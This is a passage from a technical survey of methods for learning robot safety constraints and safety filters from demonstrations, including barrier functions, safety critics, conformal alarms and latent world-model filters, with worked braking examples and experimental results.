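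*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that needs neither unsafe recordings nor a given model of the dynamics. The method learns a dynamics model from the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts the results. If a changed sequence has a higher predicted reward than the expert's, the method treats it as a probable violation and trains the constraint network to score it as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a sequence must violate the constraint at some step if the expert was globally optimal and the predictions of motion and future reward are exact. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice.

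In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together, averaged 0.707. Two earlier methods that also received recordings with possible violations averaged 0.425 and 0.379. Each method's unsafe region was the 15% of the grid it scored as most dangerous, so the comparison tests the region's shape better than its size. In the maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, a planner using the true map never violated the constraint, but one using the new method's map violated it in 8% of the time steps.

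The direction of an error matters as well as its size. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to stay at positions above −3, and the learner was given the form of this constraint but not the number. The new approach, using a single expert trajectory, estimated −2.05, which would needlessly keep the robot out of some safe positions. The better of the two earlier methods estimated −3.99, which would let the robot go almost one unit into the forbidden region.

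### A constraint that depends on the demonstrator's brakes

A driver who never hits the wall also never enters a state from which hitting it is unavoidable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) that an expert who tries to avoid only the failure states behaves exactly like one who also tries to avoid every state from which failure is unavoidable. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which of the two sets the expert was trying to avoid.

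They then work out which set a common form of constraint inference recovers. A classifier learns to distinguish the states visited by an unconstrained learner from those visited by the expert. With unlimited data and a perfect solver, its score in each state is

log (learner's visiting frequency / expert's visiting frequency),

which is infinite wherever the learner goes and the expert never does. If the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally, the infinite scores cover the failure set together with all states from which failure is unavoidable. Control theorists call this larger set the backward reachable tube, and it is the complement of the safe set.

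For a car that can brake at 4 m/s², the learner would thus recover the set where d is less than v²/8, although the actual failure set is where d is less than zero. The engineer does not have to calculate the safe set, but the result depends on the brakes of the car that supplied the demonstrations. If a second car can brake at only 2 m/s², like the car on the wet road, a filter that just checks the car's current state against the inferred constraint makes the same false-safe error as before.

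The constraint can still work if the engineer treats it as a new failure set and recalculates the safe set for the weaker brakes. To stay out of the region where d is less than v²/8, the second car must start braking at 2 m/s² while d is still at least v²/4, which is exactly the distance it needs to avoid the wall. Qadri and colleagues similarly argue that a policy optimised for the new robot's dynamics will avoid states from which the robot would be forced into the inferred set.

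Transfer in the other direction leads to needless refusals. Demonstrations from the car with the weaker brakes would yield a constraint that requires twice as much clear road as the better car needs. Recalculation does not help because the inferred set already contains states that are safe for the better car. Qadri and colleagues also expect some extra caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile robot to a clumsy one. That should not happen if the first robot can do everything the second can, because any state that is safe for the clumsy robot would then also be safe for the agile one and would never enter the inferred set.

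Their experiments used a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations. For both an agile and a less agile version of the car, the inferred constraint resembled the backward reachable tube computed from the equations of motion. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations covered poorly. Their claims about transfer come from analysis, since they did not test one car's constraint on the other. They suggest that the problem attracted little attention because earlier studies often used very agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same.

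As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, inferring a constraint from each set, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. This would permit states that are dangerous only for less agile robots. It would also permit any hazard that even one of the inferred constraints missed.

### Labels that come too late

With labelled failures, an engineer can train a cost predicate directly on states marked safe or unsafe, without having to guess why an expert avoided something. But unsafe examples are rare in a well-run system. Luo and Ma note in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) that many safe reinforcement learning methods learn what is dangerous only by contrasting safe trajectories with unsafe ones. Even on a simulated pendulum with two state variables, the methods they tested needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories. Their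 own algorithm had no violations during training on several simple tasks, but it requires a user-specified failure set and a safe starting policy.

The timing of a label determines what the classifier learns. If labels mark only the moment of impact, a car travelling at 16 m/s, 20 m from a collision it can no longer avoid, counts as safe. This is acceptable if the Bellman equation then works backwards from the failure to the states that lead to it, but not if the filter uses the classifier's output directly.

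Moving every label earlier by a fixed time helps only partly. Suppose cars approach the wall at constant speed, and the engineer labels the last second before impact as unsafe. At 16 m/s, a car passes the point of no return two seconds before impact, so the engineer labels it safe for one second after it can no longer stop in time. At 4 m/s, the point of no return comes only half a second before impact, so the engineer labels the car unsafe for half a second while it could still stop. The right lead time depends on the speed and the brakes, so the engineer still needs to know the dynamics to set the labels.

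### Safety critics and the policy behind their data

A safety critic is a network that estimates the risk of future failure after an action. Designers often train it by bootstrapping, which means that its own estimate for the next state serves as part of its training target:

risk now = 1 if the action causes failure, otherwise γ × risk at the next state and action.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant failures count for less. The formula handles late labels by spreading information from failures back to earlier states, without needing a model of the dynamics. However, it needs a policy to choose the next action. If that is the policy that collected the data, the critic learns how risky a state is for that policy.

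A driver who always brakes fully and without delay needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. With 13 m available, this driver stops with half a metre to spare, so a critic trained on those drives would rate this state as low risk. A controller that reacts half a second late covers 5 m before it starts to brake, which leaves only 8 m for the same 12.5 m stop. The critic's estimate was right for the original driver but would be a false-safe error for the new controller.

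Bootstrapping also provides no direct correction in states that the policy never visited. Tan and colleagues expected this problem in their cart-and-pole experiment, because a policy rewarded for staying safe rarely visits unsafe states, and each episode ends when it reaches one. They therefore sampled states from the known failure set and trained the network to give them a value of zero. For the plain network, this raised the share of states that satisfied the barrier conditions from 48% to 60%. This correction is possible only when the failure set is known.

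### Learning from a person who presses stop

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman and colleagues ask a person to watch a robot and stop it when its behaviour looks unsafe. The person doesn't need to demonstrate good behaviour or explain the danger. Because they can stop the robot before a crash, the labels reflect their level of caution. The learner compares each new state with its nearest neighbours in the recordings. It raises an alarm if the new state is close enough to a stopped state relative to its distance from the nearest safe one, and conformal calibration sets the threshold.

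In a test on a simulated drone that used camera images to fly through a gate, one of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 of them. The alarm system then kept its average miss rate below the chosen limit with every image encoding tested, although some encodings produced more false alarms than others.

The result changed when the drone failed in a way that the recordings did not include. In another simulation, drones collided with pillars in the upper or lower half of a room, and Feldman and colleagues set the miss-rate limit at 5%. When the training flights started only in the lower half, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started in the upper half. If a quarter of failures are of a new kind and the system misses all of those, plus 5% of the familiar ones, it misses about 29% overall. When a quarter of the training flights started in the upper half, however, the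 miss rate stayed near 5% across all the mixes of test flights. The limit roughly held when the frequency of each kind of failure changed, as long as the recordings contained some examples of each.

An accurate alarm does not automatically make a robot safe either. Feldman and colleagues used 25 labelled failures to modify a drone controller that collided in 52% of flights, and ran each modified version 50 times:

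| Change to the controller | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Switch to a recovery policy when a safety critic predicts high risk | 50% |
| Plan around the suspected unsafe region | 32% |
| Pay a penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| On an alarm, steer back towards a recorded safe flight | 14% |

The safety critic barely helped. Feldman and colleagues suspect that its recovery policy chose unfamiliar actions that the critic wrongly rated as low-risk. Such critics normally keep learning from further interaction, so the test shows how one performs with little data and no chance to improve. Planning around the suspected region moved many collisions to the corners of obstacles, where the earlier failures had provided no labels. Steering back to recorded flights did better because it kept the drone near states with evidence of safety.

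Similar limits apply to much larger learned systems. *Physical AI* describes SafeVLA, a robot model trained to complete household tasks while keeping safety costs low. SafeVLA reduced those costs in its benchmark, including under conditions unlike its training data. According to the survey, these results don't establish safety against hazards that weren't tested.

### More varied tasks, targeted queries and abstention

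Varying the tasks can reveal hazards that repeating one task can't. In the path example, 61,000 trips from the same starting point are only weak evidence about the unattractive fifth path. But if a new starting point left only the fifth path and one other, and both were equally attractive, ten trips that all avoided the fifth would multiply the likelihood of a ban by 1,024. Qadri and colleagues likewise find that demonstrations from many tasks relax the requirement that a single expert visit every safe state. Someone still has to choose a task that makes the dangerous option attractive, which is difficult when nobody knows about the danger.

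Much of the evidence on variety also comes from artificial experts. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that no public human demonstrations exist for Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated safety tasks. The available demonstrations come from algorithms, which may pursue their stated reward far more consistently than people do.

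A learner can also collect more training data where it is least certain. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) trains one cautious safety certificate and one generous one, then generates new training situations from the region where the two disagree. For a simulated four-legged robot, this narrowed the bounds on the probability of a violation from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18. Wrong guesses do no harm in simulation, but on a physical robot, collecting the most informative data may require visiting a dangerous state. Two certificates trained on the same data can also make the same mistake and so not disagree where they are wrong.

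The remaining option is abstention, where the learner marks states for which it has no evidence and the filter blocks entry to them. This reverses the convention of choosing the smallest constraint set, and it would close the fifth path until someone had checked it. Feldman and colleagues tested a simple version that raised an alarm whenever the drone was too far from any recorded safe state. The miss-rate guarantee still held, but the system produced many false alarms because new flights often started far from the recorded ones.

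## Barrier functions trained to stay near their data

An alarm that measures how far a robot is from recorded safe states can sound too late. Suppose many recorded cars drove onto the top of a steep ramp, and each recording stopped there. The top of the ramp is then familiar, but a car that drives onto it will soon roll faster than any recorded car, whatever the driver does. Several research groups have therefore treated unfamiliar states like a failure set, and trained functions that keep a system out of positions where it can no longer avoid them.

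### Looking ahead for missing data

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, start from the density P(s, a), which measures how common state s and action a are, taken together, in the training data. A simple filter would allow any action whose density is above a cut-off. Their function G instead finds the lowest density the system will meet from now on if it does its best to stay among familiar states:

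G(s, a) = max { −log P(s, a), lowest G available at the next state }.

This is the Bellman equation for the safety value function with the signs reversed and unfamiliarity in place of failure. A high G means the system will have to leave the region covered by the data.

Suppose driving onto the ramp has a density of 0.1, but the car then cannot avoid falling to a density of 0.001. Staying on the level road has a density of 0.05 at every step. With a cut-off of 0.01, the simple filter allows both and rates the ramp as more familiar. On the logarithmic scale, the cut-off is 4.6, and G is 6.9 for the ramp and 3.0 for the level road. A filter that uses G therefore allows only the level road.

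Checking the density over a longer plan does not solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a data set on which a planner ends up in a region with almost no data, even if it knows the dynamics and the densities exactly. In their construction, the data run out just beyond the planner's horizon.

In practice, the method trains one network for the density, another for G, and a policy that picks the action with the lowest G. The network for G is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the right-hand side of the equation, using the policy's action in place of the best one. An extra term raises G for actions missing from the data, because underestimating G would make unfamiliar actions look familiar.

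They used G to constrain a planner in simulations of a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a controller for a patient's glucose level. The planner constrained by G earned more reward than an unconstrained planner or planners constrained by the density alone or by disagreement among several dynamics models. The hopping robot fell over with a loose cut-off, hopped to its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one.

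### Unsafe examples made from unlikely actions

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a barrier on latent states computed from camera images, using only safe demonstrations. Because the data contain no unsafe states, the method generates its own. It first trains a behaviour-cloning model to estimate how likely the demonstrator is to choose each action in a given state. At each recorded state, it then samples random actions and keeps those the model rates as unlikely. A learned dynamics model predicts the state that each of these actions would lead to one step later, and the method labels that state unsafe for training.

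The loss has three terms. Writing [x]₊ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and ε for a small positive margin, they are

- [ε − h]₊, averaged over the demonstrated states;
- [ε + h]₊, averaged over the made-up unsafe states;
- [ε − (dh/dt + αh)]₊, averaged over the recorded pairs of state and action.

These are close to Robey and colleagues' three conditions, but they use unlikely actions instead of the geometric layer around the data. The loss penalises violations only at sampled points, so it does not guarantee an invariant set, as Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge.

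In a simulated room with an obstacle in the middle, a controller that headed straight for its goal spent 46.7% of the time in collision or outside the room. The filter reduced this to 0.3%. In a driving simulation, it cut the time in contact with a wall from 81% to 1.6%. The best alternative allowed only actions that the behaviour-cloning model rated as likely. At its strictest setting, the figures were 2.5% in the room and 8.8% in the driving simulation, and it interfered about 1.7 and 2.7 times as much as the filter. However, this alternative was at a disadvantage because it let the original action through when it found no acceptable action among 200 random ones.

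The made-up labels can contradict the real ones. Suppose a driver at 3 m/s, 10 m from the wall, nearly always brakes. Full throttle is unlikely there, and a tenth of a second of it would bring the car to 3.2 m/s at 9.69 m from the wall. Training would label that state unsafe, although another careful driver may have passed through it.

### Lower scores instead of unsafe labels

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) avoids this contradiction by lowering the score of an unfamiliar state without declaring it unsafe. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from a fixed data set. The barrier function method needs recordings in which each state is labeled safe or unsafe.

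Most of the loss is conventional. It makes h positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, asks the derivative condition to hold for recorded actions that led to safe states and to fail for those that led to unsafe ones, and discourages abrupt changes in h. The new term samples random actions at each safe state, predicts the next states, and penalises

τ log Σ exp(h / τ),

where the sum runs over the predicted states. This is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty falls mostly on the highest scores. If three predicted states score 2, 0.5 and −1, and τ is 0.7, about 88% of the downward push lands on the first. A state that also occurs in the safe data gets an upward push from the other terms. An unfamiliar state gets none, and its score sinks.

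Tabbara and Sibai tested their filter in four simulated environments. In the first, a point robot had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle, and the filter learned from 2,000 recorded trajectories. The second was the same task seen through overhead images, and it used 3,000 trajectories and a latent state of four numbers. The other two, Swimmer and Hopper, come from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark and require a body to move forward quickly without breaking a speed limit. The baselines were an ordinary neural barrier trained without the new term, an in-distribution barrier, and no filter.

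The ordinary and the conservative barrier both prevented every collision when given the true position as input, so the new term made no difference there. The table gives the results for the other environments. The navigation figures are averages over two controllers that imitate the recordings, and the other figures are averages over five controllers.

| Filter | Image navigation: runs with a collision | Image navigation: runs reaching the goal | Swimmer: cost / reward | Hopper: cost / reward |
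|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 95% | 1.49 / 0.32 | 0.74 / 0.29 |
| Ordinary neural barrier | 11% | 73% | 2.34 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.27 |
| In-distribution barrier | 12% | 97% | 5.10 / 0.39 | 2.23 / 0.35 |
| Conservative barrier | 0% | 90% | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.28 |

The conservative barrier was the safest filter in all three environments and reduced performance only slightly. However, zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. A cost of 1 in the benchmark also corresponds to 20 time steps above the speed limit, so a cost of 0.59 means about 12 violations per run. FISOR, a policy trained for safety by offline reinforcement learning, had costs of only 0.01 and 0.03 but earned almost no reward.

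The result also depended on the controller behind the filter. In the image task, when a simple controller steered straight for the goal, 4% of runs with the conservative barrier collided and only 58% reached the goal. With one of the five controllers tested on Swimmer and Hopper, the cost stayed above 1 in both environments. Tabbara and Sibai explain that an unverified barrier violates its derivative condition for some combinations of state and action, and the controller determines which of those combinations occur. They offer no formal guarantee.

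The in-distribution barrier did far worse in these tests than in the paper that introduced it. With the true position as input and the simple controller, it collided in every run. Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to recorded trajectories that were so close together that the made-up unsafe states overlapped with safe ones. They also found the method very sensitive to the threshold for counting an action as unlikely, and some settings gave every state nearly the same score. The two papers used different data and different measures of collision, so the earlier results may well hold for their own data. But a filter that needs so much tuning is hard to use when nobody can safely test it on the robot first.

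### Learning from the moments before a crash

When a recording of a car ends in a crash, the crash became unavoidable at some point in the last few seconds, but nobody has marked when. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, label the collision itself unsafe, leave the nine states before it unlabelled, and classify those states during training.

For each unlabelled state, an actor network proposes the action that should raise h the most while leading to a familiar state. If the predicted next state has a positive h and passes a familiarity test, the training procedure labels the original state safe. Otherwise, it labels that state unsafe. The test uses two classifiers trained on the labelled states, one with a low threshold for classifying a state as safe and one with a high threshold. A state passes only if both classify it as safe. The run-time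 filter applies the same test to every action it considers and reports an error if none passes.

The loss penalises a barrier function h that is negative on safe states or positive on unsafe ones, and any violation of the derivative condition under the actor's action. Robey and colleagues imposed that condition on the expert's action, which works less well for mixed data. A barrier needs only one good action in each state, so it shouldn't be penalised because a driver cruised where braking was possible. In simulations with three vehicle models and stationary obstacles, the ordinary method did worse when the data came from controllers with varied settings. Removing the familiarity test noticeably slowed the new method's learning.

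Yu and colleagues also drove a real wheeled robot by hand among pedestrians for 40 minutes, about 25 of which became failed trajectories. The new filter then succeeded in 28 of 30 test runs, compared with 14 for an ordinary neural barrier, 24 for a controller that steers away from nearby obstacles, and 24 and 26 for two standard navigation packages. The advantage over the ordinary barrier is large, but two more successes than the better package is weak evidence. The robot never exceeded 0.22 m/s. Both failures occurred when pedestrians moved in ways the training data did not contain, even though the filter had a test for situations outside that data.

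### Harmless novelty and familiar danger

Methods that avoid unfamiliar states assume that unfamiliar states are dangerous and familiar ones are safe, which is often wrong. For example, a new colour of floor tile is unfamiliar but harmless, while a car with locked wheels is in danger even if the recordings contain its state many times, as they may.

The obvious drawback is needless refusals. Kang and colleagues let the user loosen the cut-off until the robot does its job, which gives less protection against errors in the model. Castañeda and colleagues try to make the filter permit as wide a range of actions as the data allow, by imposing the derivative condition on every recorded action, including those of demonstrators with different tasks. Tabbara and Sibai lower scores without assigning labels. They also tested the alternative, by taking random actions from every safe state and labelling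 all the resulting states unsafe. With a medium-sized network, this filter was more dangerous than having none. The average cost rose from 1.49 without a filter to 6.92 with it on Swimmer, and from 0.74 to 1.02 on Hopper. Treating everything new as unsafe had given neighbouring states contradictory labels, and a larger network did not fix the problem.

A filter that permits only familiar actions can also block an action needed to prevent an accident. Suppose a child steps out 1.2 m in front of a car moving at 3 m/s. Full braking stops the car in 1.125 m, while comfortable braking needs 2.25 m. If no recorded driver ever braked fully, the filter will rule out full braking, the one action that avoids the collision. A Lyapunov density model can fail this way because it restricts actions as well as states. Its cut-off protects the planner from bad predictions, which Kang and colleagues distinguish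 from satisfying physical safety constraints.

The reverse error occurs when the data contain failures that nobody has labelled. If one recorded drive in five ends in the wall, the states just before impact have an ordinary density, and adding more crashes raises it. Kang and colleagues used failure as a stand-in for leaving the data because their data sets consisted mostly of states without failures. Castañeda and colleagues rely on the demonstrator to supply only safe trajectories, which must exclude both failures and states from which failure is unavoidable. This is a demanding assumption for a large collection of recordings, because someone has to know when failure became unavoidable. The two 2025 methods use labelled failures instead, so they depend on people noticing them.

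Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-OCBF* that both in-distribution and conservative barriers describe where the data lie rather than how the system moves towards failure, and that the resulting safe sets are much too small. Tabbara and Sibai's tests showed only a small loss of reward, however, which suggests that the caution was mild, at least in those tasks. *V-OCBF* starts from a failure set that the engineer supplies and works backwards through recorded transitions, using the Bellman equation of the safety value function.

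The method learns only from recorded actions, so it doesn't have to evaluate actions that nobody tried, and it gives more weight to those with good outcomes. It does this with an expectile, a lopsided average. If half the recorded actions in a state lead to a value of 0 and half to a value of 10, the ordinary average is 5, but an expectile that weights values above the estimate nine times as heavily as values below it is 9. The learned value therefore approaches that of the best recorded driver rather than the typical one. This works if the outcomes differ because of the drivers' actions, but if they differ because of patches of ice, the learned value would reflect good luck rather than good driving. Tayal and colleagues report substantially fewer violations than earlier methods, but their proof assumes there are no learning errors.

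### The measure of familiarity is also learned

In *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, a plain-language account of the work, Kang (2022) concedes that a model meant to prevent distribution shift can suffer from it too. The original paper addresses this with error bounds, which show that a learned G still keeps the system above some density, but that the guaranteed level falls as the errors grow. Because the bound on the training error is an average over the training data, it allows roughly ten times more error at a tenth of the density, and so is weakest for the rare states that the filter is meant to assess.

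The discount factor weakens the guarantee further. With γ = 0.99 and a cut-off density of 0.01, the density guaranteed 100 steps ahead is about 0.000003, even if every network is perfect. The guarantee restarts whenever the planner finds another action that meets the cut-off. Without discounting, the guaranteed density does not decay, but the proof then requires the system to settle after a limited number of steps.

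The in-distribution and conservative barrier methods both sample unfamiliar states only one step away from the data. Castañeda and colleagues chose this deliberately, because contrasting examples close to the data are better for training. Farther out, training does not prevent h from becoming positive again, as with Robey and colleagues' barrier. The positions of the sampled states are also uncertain, because a learned dynamics model has to predict the effects of actions that were rare or absent in its own training data. Yu and colleagues' familiarity test can also fail far from the data. It detects disagreement between two classifiers, but both may classify an unfamiliar state as safe with high confidence, in which case the filter does not flag the state.

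Even a filter that is accurate on its training data changes which states the robot visits. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) trained a barrier for a robot arm on labelled states and on the steps of a planner that ignored obstacles. In use, the barrier corrected the planner's steps. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 versions of a collision classifier. When the obstacles varied at random, the barrier's success rate fell to 33.0%. They attribute the drop to the barrier's corrections, which took the planner to states that the uncorrected planner had not visited. Random obstacles also make the task harder. The 67% failure rate is not a collision rate, because a plan that avoided collisions still counted as a failure if it missed the target by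 more than 10 mm.

The usual remedy is to run the filter, label the new states it reaches, and retrain until the training data match the states the robot encounters in use. Tabbara and Sibai chose to learn from fixed data because new runs can be expensive to collect and a half-trained filter may cause accidents during them.

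## Filters built on a learned world model, and failures it did not foresee

The in-distribution barrier used a learned dynamics model to predict only one step ahead, but preventing a spill requires longer predictions. If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, although the camera still shows a full bag for a moment. Writing an equation for this would require the positions of the hidden sweets and a model of how the soft packaging, loose sweets, gripper and table interact. Nakamura and colleagues designed the latent safety filter for such cases. It learns from recordings to predict what the robot's actions lead to, and it analyses safety entirely on those predictions.

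### Computing safety on predicted futures

The world model comes first. Its encoder combines the current camera images with the model's previous prediction to produce a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state for a given action. Training needs only recorded images and actions, without labels. In the simulations, the latent state had to contain enough information to reconstruct the images. For the bag of sweets, the transition model had to predict the output of a ready-made image encoder for the next images.

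A failure classifier ℓ, trained on the hand-labelled images, then gives each latent state its margin. As with the in-distribution barrier, the loss pushes the output above a small positive value for safe examples and below the negative of that value for unsafe ones. The labels only have to mark visible failures, such as sweets on the table. The Bellman equation works backwards from these failures as before, but on latent states. If the world model predicts several possible outcomes of an action, the equation uses the average of their V values.

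Since no grid can cover hundreds of dimensions, Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning. Each practice run starts from a recorded image, which the encoder turns into a latent state. The transition model then predicts the states that follow. In the car experiment, they stopped each run after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. For the robot arms, one network learns V, and another learns to choose the action that leads to the highest V and serves as the backup policy. The robot never moves during this training, so any spill in a practice run is only simulated.

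In use, the filter predicts the next state with the world model and switches between the controller and the backup policy according to V. On the real robot, it ran this check 15 times a second.

The classifier limits each filter to one kind of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the failure after training by supplying a picture of the state to avoid. The margin then falls as the robot's latent state becomes more similar to the picture's. But someone still has to think of the failure, and the value function still depends on the world model's predictions.

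### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded failure, the classifier marked only the last frame, number 28, as a failure, but V was already negative at frame 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip. Without a filter, the arm toppled a red block in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs. With a safety critic trained on the same world model, the arm toppled a block in 28% of runs. A stricter threshold for the critic lowered this to 22% but left 70% of the runs unfinished.

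For the test with real sweets, the world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of clean lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations in which a hidden seal kept the sweets in the bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only a single sweet fell out. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise failure rate, but the spills became both rarer and smaller. A well-trained controller performed equally well with and without the filter, so the filter wasn't preventing spills just by stopping the robot from lifting anything.

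Two further tests changed the world model's training data. In the first, the model for a simulated car learned only from drives that went straight or turned left. Because the data included no right turns, the resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, which led to needless refusals.

In the second, the researchers replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill, but changed the bag. The filter still prevented the spill when the bag was a new colour or lay on a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder matched the new bags to the familiar ones, while the transition model kept predicting the motion of the bags it had seen in training. They acknowledge that the filter can only protect against outcomes its world model can predict. Its training data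 must therefore include some failures.

### A predicted jump to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a gap in the data can produce a false-safe error. A simulated car moving at constant speed must steer around a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but none of the recorded drives enters the rectangle. When the world model predicted the result of steering into the rectangle, the predicted images showed the car reaching it and then jumping to a safe place elsewhere. Researchers call this kind of plausible but wrong prediction a hallucination.

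The Bellman equation carries such an error back to earlier states. In the earlier example, the car is 20 m from the wall at 16 m/s, and the true V is −12. Full braking brings it to 6 m after one second, and it hits the wall during the next. Suppose the recordings contain no collisions, and the transition model replaces the crash with a scene like those in the recordings, such as a car parked 30 m from the wall, where V is 30. At 6 m the equation takes the smaller of 6 and 30, and at 20 m it takes the smaller of 20 and 6. V at the start is therefore +6, and the filter approves a state from which the car is certain to crash.

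Even a perfect classifier would miss the crash in this example, because the transition model never predicts a crashed car for it to assess. The backup policy is affected too, because it learns to choose the action with the best predicted outcome, which may be one whose danger the model fails to predict. In a later experiment with blocks, Seo and colleagues saw the original filter propose unsafe actions for this reason.

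### Disagreement as a second kind of failure

Checking whether the predicted scene looks familiar doesn't help much, because the jump ends in a familiar scene and only the step leading there is unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues' modified filter, UNISafe, therefore scores each latent state together with the action taken in it.

The score comes from an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot arms. They learn from the same recorded transitions but start from different random weights. Each predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution with a mean and variance. Training brings the predictions together where there are many similar recordings. They often differ where there are none, although they can also be similar and wrong. Seo and colleagues keep the ensemble separate from the world model because training several complete world models takes a lot of computation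 and, in their tests, gave less reliable estimates.

They measure disagreement by the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = entropy of the pooled prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero, however noisy that distribution is. Suppose two networks predict positions 40 cm apart. If each predicts a standard deviation of 10 cm, their predictions barely overlap and u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each standard deviation is 1 m, the same gap gives a u of only 0.02. The score is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

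The filter also needs a limit ε on u, above which it treats a transition as out-of-distribution. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories, 100 of them in the block experiment. They took the 95th percentile of u within each trajectory and used the 96th smallest of these 100 values as the limit. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its transitions exceed the limit.

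This guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar transitions that go undetected, because the calibration set contains none. The calibration described earlier for robot alarms could limit missed detections because it used actions known to be unsafe.

Finally, UNISafe adds u to the latent state and changes the margin to

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the ensemble disagrees too much. In the wall example, suppose the jump to the parked car has a high u, which makes its margin −1. V is then −1 at 6 m and also at 20 m, so the filter rejects the state while there is still clear road ahead. Like a Lyapunov density model, it looks ahead for gaps in the data, but it looks for labelled failures at the same time. In practice, the value network for the robot arms doesn't receive u as an input.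 The score affects its training through the margin, and the filter checks u separately for each proposed action.

### How much the ensemble helps in the toy car

Because the equations of motion for the simulated car are known, Seo and colleagues could compare each filter with the exact safe set. In their first test, the car had to stay within a horizontal band, and all 1,000 training drives did so. No failure appeared in the data, so a filter could only infer the danger from the lack of recordings. They compared several ways of measuring unfamiliarity, all calibrated on the same held-out drives:

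| Measure of unfamiliarity | Unsafe states identified | Safe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state | 56% | 99% |
| Density of the latent state and action | 87% | 98% |
| Largest noise predicted by any network | 88% | 78% |
| Variance of the networks' mean predictions | 97% | 88% |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 95% | 93% |

The latent density check approved 44% of the unsafe states. Adding the action to the check reduced this to 13%, which fits the explanation that predicted jumps end in familiar places. The ensemble's Jensen–Rényi score did slightly better than the simpler variance measure, but only when both kinds of error were weighted equally. If only false-safe errors mattered, the variance measure would be slightly better. In simulated drives from random starting points, however, the car stayed safe 96.7% of the time with the Jensen–Rényi score, 93.8% with the variance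 measure and 64% with the latent density check.

The filter's performance depends as much on the limit as on the score. When Seo and colleagues raised the calibrated limit, ε, by 0.3, the filter identified only 43% of unsafe states.

The second test used a round obstacle and 1,000 drives by an expert that never entered the unsafe set. The researchers added between 0 and 1,000 random drives, some of which hit the obstacle. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states accepted and the share of unsafe states identified:

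| Random drives added | Failures among recorded states | Original filter | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

With no failures in the data, the original filter did no better than chance. With 500 random drives, the ensemble no longer made any difference. Adding data removed the errors without any change to the method, which is good evidence that missing data caused them. But the car needed hundreds of random drives in a world with three state variables, and few owners would let a real robot crash that often.

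With 50 random drives, the original filter wrongly approved 30% of the unsafe states, compared with 5% for the ensemble version. A test that samples starting points at random would have missed most of the improvement. From about 10,000 starts where escape was possible, the original backup policy kept the car safe 98% of the time and the new one 97%. From 181 difficult starts, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, the original policy kept it safe 63% of the time and the new one 82%.

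The toy experiment also relied on information that a real robot would not have. A car that avoids the obstacle may drive off the edge of the recorded area, which is unfamiliar but harmless. To stop the filter from penalising this, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A robot with only a camera can't use this method to tell harmless unfamiliar places from dangerous ones.

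### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

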